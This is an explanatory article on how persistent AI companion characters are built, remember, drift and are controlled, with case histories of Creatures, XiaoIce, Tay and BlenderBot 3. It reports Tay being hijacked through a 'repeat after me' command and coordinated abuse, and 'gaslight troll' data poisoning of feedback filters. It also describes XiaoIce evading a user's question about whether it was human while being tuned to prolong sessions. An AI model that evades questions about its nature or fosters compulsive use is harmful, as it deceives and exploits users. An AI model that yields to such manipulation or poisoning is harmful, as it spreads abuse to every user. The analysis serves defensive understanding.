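# Virtual AI characters with lasting personalities: how they learn, remember, drift and are controlled

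## What a virtual AI character is made of

A virtual AI character is software that presents an invented personality, with a name, a history and a way of speaking, and keeps that personality from one conversation to the next. Companion apps are the best-known kind. Others include game characters and personal agents that run errands for their owner under an identity of their own. An early precursor was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chat program, which people confided in although it mostly turned their own sentences back into questions. By May 2026, the service Character.AI had more than eighteen million user-written characters, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026).

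Two American states now define companion chatbots in law, and both definitions include persistence. New York's statute covers systems that retain information across sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. California's covers systems that, among other things, can sustain a relationship over many interactions.

Rijo describes a typical AI companion as a large language model inside three layers: a definition of the character, a store of memories, and human-like cues such as typing indicators and the odd "um". The model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, so anything that lasts about a character must be either saved as text by other software or trained into the model. Which of these is used determines who can change the character and how it can go wrong.

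### The language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model's abilities depend on its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a neural network consists of many connected units, and that each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces something useful.

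Activations are a different set of numbers, the ones a model computes while it processes a particular text. The weights are there before the message arrives and stay the same afterwards, while the activations change with every word. (Researchers can alter activations during use to strengthen or weaken a trait, a technique known as steering.)

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base, asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences.

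This further training is called fine-tuning. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people pick the better of two answers and train the model towards those choices. Both methods change the weights, and much of the effect is on the model's manner. In another of Lambert's examples, someone is panicking about a presentation. In one style, the reply is to "stop overthinking it", while a warmer reply starts by acknowledging that it sounds stressful. After fine-tuning, most commercial models have a polite, helpful personality, known as the default assistant. An invented character is added on top of this personality, and the model tends to return to the default.

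The last piece is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read when it writes a reply. Anthropic compares it to working memory. The model can use a fact in its reply only if that fact is in the window or in the weights.

### How one reply comes about

Bram is an invented example of an AI companion, a retired ferry captain who is gruff, superstitious and fond of crosswords. On Monday his user, Jonas, mentions a coming job interview at the harbour authority. On Thursday Jonas types that the interview was today and he thinks it went badly.

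The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and saves its files. The harness starts with the character definition, the text that describes who Bram is and how he behaves. This text usually goes into the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. The model reads the system prompt before the conversation, and developers train it to give those instructions more weight. SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters, sends the name, description, personality summary and scenario to the model with every request, according to its *Character Design* documentation. It sends the character's opening message once, at the start of the chat. It includes sample dialogues only while there is room, and drops them block by block as the chat grows. So by the hundredth message, some of the material that showed the model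 how Bram talks may be gone, even though nobody has edited anything. Convai, which makes characters for virtual worlds, similarly separates a core description of up to 1,000 words from a speaking style with sample lines in its *character description* page.

Next the harness fetches memories. A common method is to convert the new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieve the stored records with the closest embeddings. Some systems also score records for age and importance. Here the harness should find Monday's note about the harbour authority. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) describes a system that searches two collections, the character's fixed biography and a growing record of conversations. When an old exchange matches well, the harness uses it to search the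 biography a second time. In Bram's case, talk of a failed interview might bring up the job he lost at nineteen.

The recent conversation comes next, or as much of it as fits. In SillyTavern's example of an older model with a 2,048-token window, a 1,000-token character definition takes up about half the window, which leaves room for about three exchanges with replies of 200 to 300 tokens. Current windows are much larger, so a harness could often send the whole history every time, but this can be expensive. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared sending the whole history with retrieving facts from a memory store, which reduced a history averaging 101,601 tokens to 2,909. The models that reread everything recalled more on most of the tests, but the memory store became cheaper after about ten interactions, which a companion reaches in a few days.

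The model now writes Bram's answer, one token at a time. Many services pass the draft through a filter, often a second model, which blocks or replaces text that breaks the company's rules. The replacement still appears under Bram's name, so a company can change how a character comes across without editing its definition.

Last, the harness saves new memories. The two-collection design stores each message and its reply together as soon as the turn ends. Resetting the chat deletes these records but not the biography. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026), which runs a companion on small local hardware, delays the heavy work until the user goes quiet. The model then extracts long-term memories and a user profile from the session, and merges them with the older ones or overwrites the older ones. Some harnesses add a reflection, a step in which the model draws general conclusions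 from stored memories ("Jonas always thinks he has failed") and saves them as new memories, which the next search can return as readily as anything Jonas actually said.

### Three places where a trait can live

Bram's gruffness could come from a line in the character definition. It could also come from the memory store, if that holds forty conversations in which he was gruff and the model continues the pattern. Or a developer could have fine-tuned the model on thousands of gruff replies, which would put the trait in the weights, so the definition need not mention it.

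| Place | Who can change it | How fast | Can one undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The character's author, the operator, in some systems the agent itself | From the next reply | Yes, by putting the old text back |
| Memory store | Every conversation adds to it; users can often delete entries | Within a turn, or after the session | In part: someone has to find the record and whatever the system later built on it |
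| Weights | Whoever trains the model | Usually hours to months | Only if the developer kept the old weights and still runs them |

Deleting information from a memory store can be complicated. ChatGPT, for instance, keeps saved memories separate from details it derives from past chats. When a user turns off the derived details, OpenAI schedules them for deletion within 30 days but keeps the saved memories and the original chats.

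*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a formula for how hard each layer is to govern. It multiplies the layer's rate of change, its effect on behaviour and (1 − reversibility), then divides the result by the layer's visibility plus a small constant (0.05). The self-description layer changes constantly, but anyone can read it and restore it, so it scores 0.02. Memory scores 0.61 and runtime changes to the weights score 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by hand as an illustration and did not measure them. The ordering still seems sensible, and it explains why the part of a character that is easiest to inspect can be the part an operator has least reason to worry about.

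The places also interact. In a small experiment, Tallam gave a model a cautious self-description, swapped it for a decisive one, let the system store memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the cautious text. A second model scored the answers to five workplace dilemmas for decisiveness. The score was 2.0 under the original text, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). A follow-up on two other models, without a model as judge, again found answers far from the originals. It could not establish that the memories were the cause, because no condition both restored the description and emptied the memory, and any extra text in the window might shift the answers. Five tasks are limited evidence, but they are reason enough for an operator who restores a description and keeps the memories to check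 the character's answers.

### Learning while the weights stand still

Most current characters learn new facts without any change to the model's weights. Bram can ask on Friday whether the harbour authority has called because the system saved a line of text and the harness copied it into the context window. A 2026 newspaper column, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, states that developers freeze the weights at release and that nothing users later show the model or ask it to remember changes them. *BOOKMARKS* (2026), a study of memory for role-playing, also counts memory among the methods that leave the model frozen.

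One reason to stop a model from learning after release is that teaching a network something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The other is trust. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," says Gabe Goodhart of IBM in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, adding that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. A companion is meant to adapt to its user, but if the model kept learning, safety tests done before release would no longer describe the model people were talking to.

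If someone deletes the definition and the memory store, Bram is gone, but the same model can still play other characters. This may change. Mint describes work at MIT from June 2025 in which models wrote training notes and used them to update their own weights. One small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%.

### Growth and drift

Some change is part of the design, since a character that never changed would be odd company over several years. Bram may soften towards Jonas, for example, or take up a hobby. Drift is unintended change in a character's behaviour or self-description away from its definition. Measuring how far a character has changed is not enough to tell the two apart, because the same softening could come from a developing friendship or from the model reverting to its default assistant persona.

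Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do AI Personas Grow?* whether characters' personalities change after life events as people's do. They wrote 100 characters, gave each a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, put it through an event such as a promotion, a divorce or a chronic illness, and then repeated the questionnaire. They did this with 11 events on 11 models and compared the results with long-term studies of people, who tend to become more conscientious after a promotion and less so after retiring. The characters changed more after an event than on a retest without one. But their traits shifted about as often where human studies document no particular direction of change as where they do, and shifts that matched the human direction were usually smaller than in people. The characters also varied three to four times less from one another than people do. Much of the change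 therefore had little to do with which event occurred, and a designer who wants believable growth probably has to write it in.

### Four routes to drift

Drift can happen within a single long conversation, as text piles up after the character's definition and the model follows the definition less closely. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds. They suggested that the system prompt carries less weight as the conversation grows. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that characters faded towards the model's ordinary behaviour, but less so when the dialogue was about the character. Bram should therefore stay in character better when talking about ferries than when spending an evening on Jonas's tax return. Models playing a character also followed instructions worse than the same models without one, and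 the gap narrowed as the character faded, so an operator who watches only task scores could mistake drift for improvement.

Accumulated memories can change a character over weeks, even if every conversation goes well. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising distorts what a system stores, because each summary drops detail and the next one starts from what is left. "Jonas didn't mind a joke about his tie" could become "Jonas likes teasing", and later "Jonas enjoys insults". Bram would then be acting reasonably, but on a false record. The paper also notes that biased memories can lead an agent to depart from its original instructions.

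The model weights behind a character can change when a company trains its model further or switches to another one. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) loaded the same character text and memories onto three models and ran 5,760 tests of whether the agent would stick to workplace rules under pressure. Compliance differed significantly in two of the three pairings, by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points. These gaps are small, and rule-keeping is only a small part of a personality. A greater concern for operators is that all three models promised strong compliance in every run, so asking the agent about itself would not have revealed the differences. The character text raised compliance by 5.8 points on one model but made no reliable difference on the other two. Adding a note telling the agent that its identity was unchanged had no significant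 effect.

Finally, the author or the company can edit the character's definition. The agent can too, if it is allowed to rewrite its own identity file, the stored definition it reads at the start of a session. *MicroVerse* (2026) tracks how simulated agents' stated identities change over time, and cautions that a kind remark from a ruthless character may reflect the underlying model's tendencies rather than anything the character experienced.

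A harness can also fail to load the definition, which has the same effect as an unintended edit. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined this. With the text loaded, none of 46 probes showed the character failing. Without it, the outcome depended on what came just before. After a conversation with a person that was full of the character's voice, all 20 sessions stayed in character, but after a single "heartbeat", an automatic check-in, all 10 sessions failed in some way, 8 of them visibly. Restoring the text reversed the effect.

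## Characters that learned from their users, 1996 to 2022

The pets in *Creatures*, a game by the British company Millennium Interactive that went on sale in late 1996, were among the first commercial AI characters. Each pet had its own small neural network whose weights changed as people played, whereas most characters today run on a model whose weights stay fixed. By October 1998 the game had sold 600,000 copies, according to Times Higher Education.

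### Pets that learned from strokes and slaps

In the game *Creatures*, the player looks after furry, large-eyed animals in a closed world with toys, food, lifts and harmful bacteria. The mouse pointer is a hand that can stroke a creature as a reward or slap it as a punishment. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) explain what happens inside the animal in a technical paper, also called *Creatures*.

A creature's brain started with about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections. Around 128 inputs carried what the creature sensed. Each of 640 concept cells came to stand for a combination of up to four inputs, such as something big, green and staring. Another 16 cells stood for actions, such as walking west or switching on the object in view, and the creature took the action whose cell was most active. It learned as the connections between concepts and actions changed.

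Strokes and slaps were only part of the teaching. Each creature also had a simulated body chemistry, in which chemicals stood for drives such as hunger and the wish to avoid pain. Two reactions turned changes in the drives into lessons:

- drive raiser → drive + punishment
- drive reducer + drive → reward

The second reaction needs both food and hunger, so food reduces hunger but produces reward only if the creature has some hunger to begin with. A creature therefore learned to eat when hungry and not when full, without anyone writing a rule for when to eat.

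A reward often comes some time after the act that earned it. To deal with this, each connection into an action cell had a susceptibility value, which rose while the connection was helping to trigger the current action and then faded. When a reward or punishment chemical appeared, it changed the connections that were still susceptible. (A player who slapped too late was presumably punishing something else.)

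Each connection also had two weights. The short-term weight changed sharply after a reward or punishment, then moved back towards the long-term weight, which moved much more slowly towards the short-term one. One bad meeting with a big green thing was enough to put a creature off big green things immediately. If later meetings went better, the effect faded, because the long-term weight acted as a running average over many episodes. This is a sensible design for a personality, which should react to a single event without being permanently ruled by it.

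Each character started with about 320 genes, which coded for receptors, chemical reactions and groups of neurons rather than directly for traits such as fearlessness. Temperament emerged from how these parts worked together. Offspring inherited a mixture of both parents' genes, with occasional mutations. Neighbouring genes tended to be inherited together, so a temperament could run in a family along with a type of face.

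It is unclear how much personality the creatures had. Grand and colleagues thought they appeared to learn, and saw some cooperate in playing with a ball or chase each other in what looked like unrequited love. But they could not tell how much of this was genuine and how much came from observers reading human motives into the behavior. Their paper contains no experiment. They described the project as engineering and wrote that the sales figures would be its results.

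A creature had no written character definition. Its habits existed only as numbers in a neural network, so it had no intended personality to drift from, and its owner had no text to restore after a bad upbringing. This did little harm, because a creature lived on one home computer unless its owner emailed it to somebody, and the people who spoiled it were the ones who had to put up with it. Each of the chatbots that followed had a single character shared by all its users.

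### XiaoIce and its "desired" users

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in May 2014. By July 2018 it had 660 million active users on more than 40 platforms in five countries, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018).

To choose a personality for the Chinese XiaoIce, the designers collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether the conversations contained things like swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and who knows a great deal without showing off. The data supports this choice less than it seems to, because it showed who tends to be polite in chats rather than whom people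 want as a companion. A polite older character might have worked just as well.

Zhou and colleagues describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions that earn a reward. At every turn the system looks at the state of the dialogue, which includes the user's message (rewritten to make sense without the rest of the chat), an estimate of the user's mood and interests, and a profile that the reply should match. An upper level then picks one of about 230 skills, such as general chat, music, weather or comforting, and a lower level within that skill picks the reply. In one example, a chat about a singing contest passes to the music skill, then to a skill that plays songs, and later to one for concert tickets.

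In practice, the reward shaped XiaoIce largely through its engineers' decisions, whereas the creatures had learned from reward themselves. The upper level consisted of triggers, some of them trained classifiers and others simple keyword rules, and developers wrote the replies and rules of most skills by hand. Much of the trial and error took place inside the company, where developers gave a new feature to some users, compared the results with those of other users, and kept what worked.

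General chat, the most important skill, was more automatic. For each message, the system fetched up to 400 replies from a database of old conversations and up to 400 sentences from lectures and news articles, and a neural network wrote up to 20 new replies. A ranking model scored all of these candidates, and the system picked one at random from those above a threshold. The database at first held conversations from the internet. After the launch, Microsoft added XiaoIce's own conversations, which came to more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies by May 2018. Eventually, 70% of XiaoIce's replies were ones it had given before.

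Users taught XiaoIce mainly by adding to a store of replies, which developers also used to train its neural network. A filter removed inappropriate content and admitted only replies that fitted the character's personality. The filtered store probably helped keep the character consistent, since most of XiaoIce's replies had already passed the filter, but it would also have preserved any quirk that the filter let through.

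### What a target of longer conversations does to a character

The reward was conversation turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between the user and the chatbot in one sitting. The first generation of XiaoIce averaged 5. The third reached 19 in August 2015, and the fourth reached 23 a year later. The average remained at 23 through 2018. In the company's own user study, conversations between people averaged 9. Single components made much smaller differences. A topic manager, which changes the subject when XiaoIce has little to say or the user's answers become dull, added 0.5 turns in a one-month test.

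The designers knew that a chatbot could inflate such a measure. Asking "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a session, but few people come back for more of it. They therefore averaged over one to six months, and they kept practical skills even though these finish quickly and lower the average. They also counted active users. A new empathy module made no significant difference to CPS, yet active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. These methods are a reasonable defence against such tricks, but they do not distinguish users who return because the conversations do them good from users who have trouble stopping.

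The paper's own examples show some effects on the character. To train the ranking model, raters scored replies from 0 to 2, where 0 meant that the reply would probably end the conversation and 2 that it would drive it forward. When a user in one test message had a stomach ache, asking whether the user had been drinking hot water scored 1, while inviting the user to come and talk to XiaoIce as a distraction scored 2. In another example, a user says that he is bored and going to bed. XiaoIce brings up a song, and the paper presents this as the topic manager working well.

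A third user asks in his first session whether XiaoIce is human. XiaoIce replies that he will know after chatting more, although according to the same paper, users should never be confused about this. Weeks later he says that a woman has turned him down, and XiaoIce replies that somebody turned it down today too.

All of these replies suit a warm, playful 18-year-old and also keep people talking, and the system favoured them for both reasons. A reply that only said good night would have scored worse. Zhou and colleagues report no test that separates the two influences, such as giving the same written personality a different target, so it remains unclear how much of XiaoIce's warmth came from the design and how much from the target. Years of selecting for longer sessions seems likely to favour the clingier version of any trait.

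The longest text conversation in the logs lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. Microsoft set a 30-minute limit on sessions to make users take breaks. The paper warns that XiaoIce's personality is more perfect than any human's and could give users unrealistic expectations or addict them. It suggests that XiaoIce tell people to go to bed when they start something long at two in the morning. The designers had to add these limits separately because they work against the target of more turns per session, and tuning for that target is unlikely to produce a character that suggests stopping.

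### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Its character was a good-natured young American woman. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

That Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", a passage quoted in the Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016). He took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. A spokesperson had earlier blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

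There is little evidence of how Tay learned, although people usually tell the story as one about a machine that learned bigotry from the public. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. Neither description explains what changed inside the system when somebody talked to it.

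Tay could post offensive messages without learning anything, because users could write "repeat after me" and it would post whatever followed. A student newspaper reported this detail, which fits the spokesperson's remark about commenting skills. eWeek adds that Tay began by parroting and ended up producing offensive messages of its own. Those messages could have come from new weights, from a growing store of users' sentences like XiaoIce's database, or from the text of the conversation in progress. Microsoft did not say in its statement which of these was the source, or what share of the posts were plain echoes.

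The lesson to draw from Tay depends on what caused its posts. If Tay was mostly repeating users' words on command, the remedy was to remove that command. If it stored what people wrote and reused it, the stored text needed a filter. Live training was to blame only if the model's weights changed during the day. A week after the shutdown, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted about drugs before the company took it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

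### Collecting lessons first and training later

In August 2022, six years after Tay, Meta launched BlenderBot 3, another chatbot meant to learn from the public, on a website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. The paper describes the chatbot as continually learning, but explains in a footnote that training takes place in large batches and that the model "is not updated online". BlenderBot 3 could save a fact about a user in its memory store during a chat, but its weights would change only after researchers had collected and sorted the conversations.

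For each reply, the model decided whether to search the internet, wrote the search query, picked out the useful passage, decided whether to consult its memory, and then wrote the answer. A mistake at any step could lead to a poor answer, and a thumbs-down did not show where the mistake was.

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared different kinds of feedback. Paid raters chatted with several models about some 1,100 tasks that other people had suggested, from healthy recipes to gravel driveways. They marked each reply as good or bad. When a reply was bad, they wrote down what was wrong and chose the step that had failed. They then supplied a better search query, pointed to the right passage or wrote a better reply, and the conversation continued from the corrected version. The study gathered feedback on more than 14,000 conversations.

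The table shows the share of BlenderBot 2's replies that were good after it was trained on each kind of feedback. BlenderBot 2, the previous version, had about 3 billion parameters (weights).

| Feedback used in training | Good replies |
|---|---|
| None | 33.2% |
| Good or bad, used to choose among finished replies | 36.1% |
| Written comments | 37.0% |
| Good or bad, used while writing (Director) | 37.8% |
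| A better final reply | 40.3% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% |
| Corrections to the step that failed, plus good or bad (Director) | 47.0% |

The Director method gives the model a second output. For each possible next word, the first output estimates how likely the word is, and the second estimates how likely it is to lead to an acceptable reply. The model combines the two estimates for each word as it writes, whereas choosing among finished replies helps only if one of them is good.

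The largest BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on the step-by-step corrections and gave good replies 64.8% of the time. OPT-175B, the general model on which it was built, did so 43.0% of the time with a few examples in its prompt. The corrections came from conversations with much smaller models, so a company can reuse the corrections it has collected when it replaces its model. A second round of training, on newly collected feedback, slightly raised the score for overlap with good answers on tasks new to the model, from 20.9 to 21.5.

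These figures measure whether the chatbot did what people asked, which is only part of what a character needs to do. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on Persona-Chat, a set of conversations between people playing short invented profiles. In ordinary chats, raters found the largest version knowledgeable in 46.4% of its turns, up from 14.7% for the first BlenderBot. They found it consistent in 85.8%, down from 87.0%, and engaging in 88.1%, down from 93.9%. Most of the feedback had been about searching and answering, and those were the skills that improved.

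BlenderBot 3's safety depended largely on a separate classifier that judged whether the user's message and the draft reply were safe. A list of keywords provided a second check, and fixed messages covered subjects such as self-harm. If either the message or the draft failed, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject. Its predecessor had instead learned safe behaviour in its own training. Shuster and colleagues preferred the separate classifier because their evaluations showed it to be safer without making the chatbot duller. Developers can also replace it without changing the character. Users still marked 0.16% of the largest model's messages as rude or inappropriate.

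### Judging the teacher by the whole record

Anyone training on public feedback first needs a way to recognise people who deliberately give false feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to look at everything a user has contributed instead of one message at a time.

They built a small artificial community. Each member contributed about ten messages and labelled each one safe or unsafe. Half the members were helpers, who labelled correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. They then trained a classifier on about 200 of these messages to recognise unsafe language.

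All the methods for finding trolls start by splitting the data into parts, training a checking model on all but one, and using it to predict the labels in the remaining part. This is repeated until every message has a prediction. Where the prediction differs from the user's label, either the user or the checking model is wrong. One method drops every such message. Another drops all messages from any user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. A third drops all messages from the worst users and only the doubtful messages from everyone else.

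A softer method calculates a score for each message:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the checking model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much the single message counts. With α = 0.5, a doubtful message with f = 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other labels look reliable (g = 0.9). The same message scores 0.4 if those labels look false (g = 0.2), and the system may then discard it.

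The table shows the classifier's error rate after training. The last column is for a nastier kind of troll, which the paper calls a gaslight troll. These users send only offensive messages, worded to be hard for a classifier to recognise, and label them all as safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop doubtful messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
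| Drop doubtful users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop doubtful users and doubtful messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score for message and user | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all trolls, with their identity known | 4% | 8% | 5% |

A user's record helps a good deal against ordinary trolls if the system also checks individual messages. Removing whole users without checking messages did worse than checking messages alone, partly because even trolls label some things correctly. Using both checks reduced the error to 12%, not far from the 8% possible if every troll were known.

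Against gaslight trolls, every method that used the record did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages for the checking model to learn from. They consider this kind of attack realistic, and it resembles press accounts of Tay, in which many people fed the chatbot offensive material and treated it as welcome. Such a filter would make casual vandalism much less effective, but a coordinated campaign could still get past it.

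The researchers also tested the combined score on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid raters judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the score identified the bad ones better than checking single messages did. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the artificial test.

### What the public's conversations were worth

The same group at Meta published the results of the public trial a year later in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which drew on more than 353,000 conversations. About 30% of participants were hostile, sent toxic messages or tried to trick the chatbot. Paid raters judged 45.5% of the human messages in hostile conversations to be good, compared with 77.2% of the chatbot's messages.

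Ordinary users' feedback was not always reliable. Of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate, the raters considered 45.8% good. Some of those users may have been joking or testing the system. Others may have had different standards, since people often disagree about what makes a good reply.

Xu and colleagues then tried several ways of training the 3-billion-parameter version on this material. They measured the results with a separate model that estimates whether a person would call a reply good. The starting score was 83.3%. Training on everything people had written lowered it to 79.0%, and training on everything the chatbot had written raised it only to 84.2%. Using the thumbs ratings directly gave 85.1%. The best result, 94.5%, came from having the judging model label all of the chatbot's replies, training towards the good ones and away from the bad ones, and repeating the process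 with the improved chatbot.

That last figure is inflated, because the same model provided the labels and did the grading. But human raters also judged 94.4% of the final, full-size version's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3. A company can therefore learn a good deal from its users even when some are hostile, if it has the time and the paid raters to decide what to use.

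One experiment in the study shows how a safety measure can damage a character. The researchers took conversations in which the chatbot had said something unsafe and replaced the unsafe reply with a fixed sentence saying that the subject was sensitive. After training on these examples, the chatbot gave safe replies in 99.4% of the most hostile test conversations, up from 59.8%. But its general score fell from 90.4% to 39.7%, which measuring safety alone would have missed. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained this way also uses the fixed sentence in harmless conversations. When they varied the sentence and added examples of when not to use it, the general score returned to 90.4% and the chatbot stayed safe.

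### Why live learning went out of use

By the time of BlenderBot 3, developers collected conversations with users first and trained models on them later. The studies above give practical reasons for this. Someone has to rate the conversations, and a filter that judges users by their record needs that record first. A model that changed its weights after every message would have to decide whether to trust a new user from one sentence. It might also learn from a coordinated attack before anyone noticed the attack.

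The other difficulty is that all users of a public chatbot share the same weights. In *Creatures*, a bad teacher spoiled one animal on one computer. If a public chatbot learned the same way, one user's lesson would change the character for everyone else. A company could give each user a private copy of the weights, but it would then have to store millions of different models, and no safety test could cover them all.

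Companies also found that a memory store could provide much of the expected benefit of live learning, without what one user taught a character changing it for anyone else. This is still the usual arrangement in 2026, and any training on users' conversations affects only later versions of the model.

Delay does not solve everything, because the filter can still miss some mistakes. Ju and colleagues tested only one round of filtering and training. If a company repeated the cycle many times, each version of the chatbot would influence the conversations the next one learns from. The missed mistakes could be corrected over those rounds, or they could add up.

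## Writing and training a personality, 2018 to 2026

XiaoIce's personality was spread over a filter, a ranking model and about 230 skills, so a developer who wanted a different character would have had to redo much of the system. In 2018, researchers at Facebook tried a simpler method, in which they gave a chatbot a few sentences about who it was and trained it to take them into account.

### Five sentences about a stranger

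Chatbots of the time learned from film subtitles or Twitter, which mix the words of thousands of people, so they had no particular personality. A chatbot might claim to have a dog in one message and no pets in the next. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, addressed this with Persona-Chat, the data set on which BlenderBot 3 later trained. They paid people online to invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". They then collected 10,907 conversations by pairing up other workers, giving each a character at random and asking them to get to know each other. In one, a worker playing an artist with four children tells a childless stranger that he gets to keep all the popcorn for himself. He answers "And Cheetos at the moment!" because his character's profile mentions them.

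One of the models they trained finds the relevant part of the profile like this:

q⁺ = q + Σ sᵢpᵢ

Here q is the conversation so far, converted into a list of numbers, and pᵢ is one sentence of the profile in the same form. The better that sentence matches the conversation, the larger its weight sᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If somebody asks about pets, a sentence about a cat gets most of the weight. The model then picks the reply closest to q⁺.

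This model picked the right reply out of 20 candidates 31.8% of the time without a profile and 50.9% of the time with one. But people playing a character tend to reuse the words of its profile, so Zhang and colleagues also asked other workers to reword the profiles. "I like basketball", for example, became "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". With the reworded profiles, the model scored only 35.4%, so most of the gain had come from matching words.

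People chatted with another of the models and then had to say which of two profiles it had been using. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 59% for a version with no profile, where guessing would give 50%. They rated the version with a profile slightly higher for consistency (3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.36) but lower for engagingness (3.50, compared with 3.88), though individual ratings varied widely. Zhang and colleagues also saw signs that it focused less on the other person, perhaps because it was talking about itself.

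### A character definition, line by line

Current language models can follow a profile without special training, and many definitions are much longer than five sentences. A short one for Bram, the retired ferry captain, might read:

- Bram is 71 and captained the harbour ferry for forty years.
- He is very gruff, a bit superstitious and fond of crosswords.
- He shows affection by criticising people's shoes.
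- Asked whether he misses the sea, he says: "I miss the tips."
- He knows tides, engines and local gossip. Questions about computers baffle him.
- He never decides what the user says, does or feels.
- If the user sincerely asks, he admits that he is an AI.

Bram's age and career, like a Persona-Chat profile, set facts that the model would otherwise invent again in each conversation.

Adjectives such as "gruff" and qualifiers such as "very" and "a bit" do affect a model's personality when they appear in its prompt. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) combined 104 adjectives with such qualifiers to set a trait at nine levels. The traits were the Big Five, which psychologists measure most often: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In eleven of twelve models, scores on a personality questionnaire closely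 tracked the level set in the prompt.

Setting several traits at once was harder. When the prompt described only agreeableness, the small model Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose from 2.37 at the lowest prompted level to 4.12 at the highest, on a scale of 1 to 5. When the prompt set all five traits, the score rose only from 2.88 to 3.52. Larger models did much better. With a small model, an author is probably wise to set only two or three traits.

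An adjective in a prompt can also have unintended effects. When openness was set extremely low, the largest Flan-PaLM model wrote social media posts expressing conservative political views, which the prompt had not mentioned. A character described as an elderly, superstitious sailor may likewise express opinions that his author never wrote.

The line about shoes shows how Bram is gruff. The word "gruff" alone would also fit a captain who tells Jonas he deserved to fail his interview.

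The reply about tips gives the model a sample of Bram's voice. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, quotes one who gets the best results from "straight-up dialogue examples" and another who writes a paragraph of traits. Some users edit a nearly right reply so that the next one comes closer. One warns that people who write single sentences will soon get single sentences back. These are untested impressions, but they fit how the model works, since it continues whatever pattern is in its context window. M2-her, a role-play model by the Chinese company MiniMax, has separate fields for sample messages, according to AI-Radar's *MiniMax Introduces M2-her*.

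The line about computers is difficult for a model, which has learned a great deal about computers and has to act as if it had not. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, asked several imitations of Beethoven to write a sorting program in Python. ChatGPT, playing him from a written description, replied that it was not familiar with Python, but then explained that arranging notes in a composition is much like arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm.

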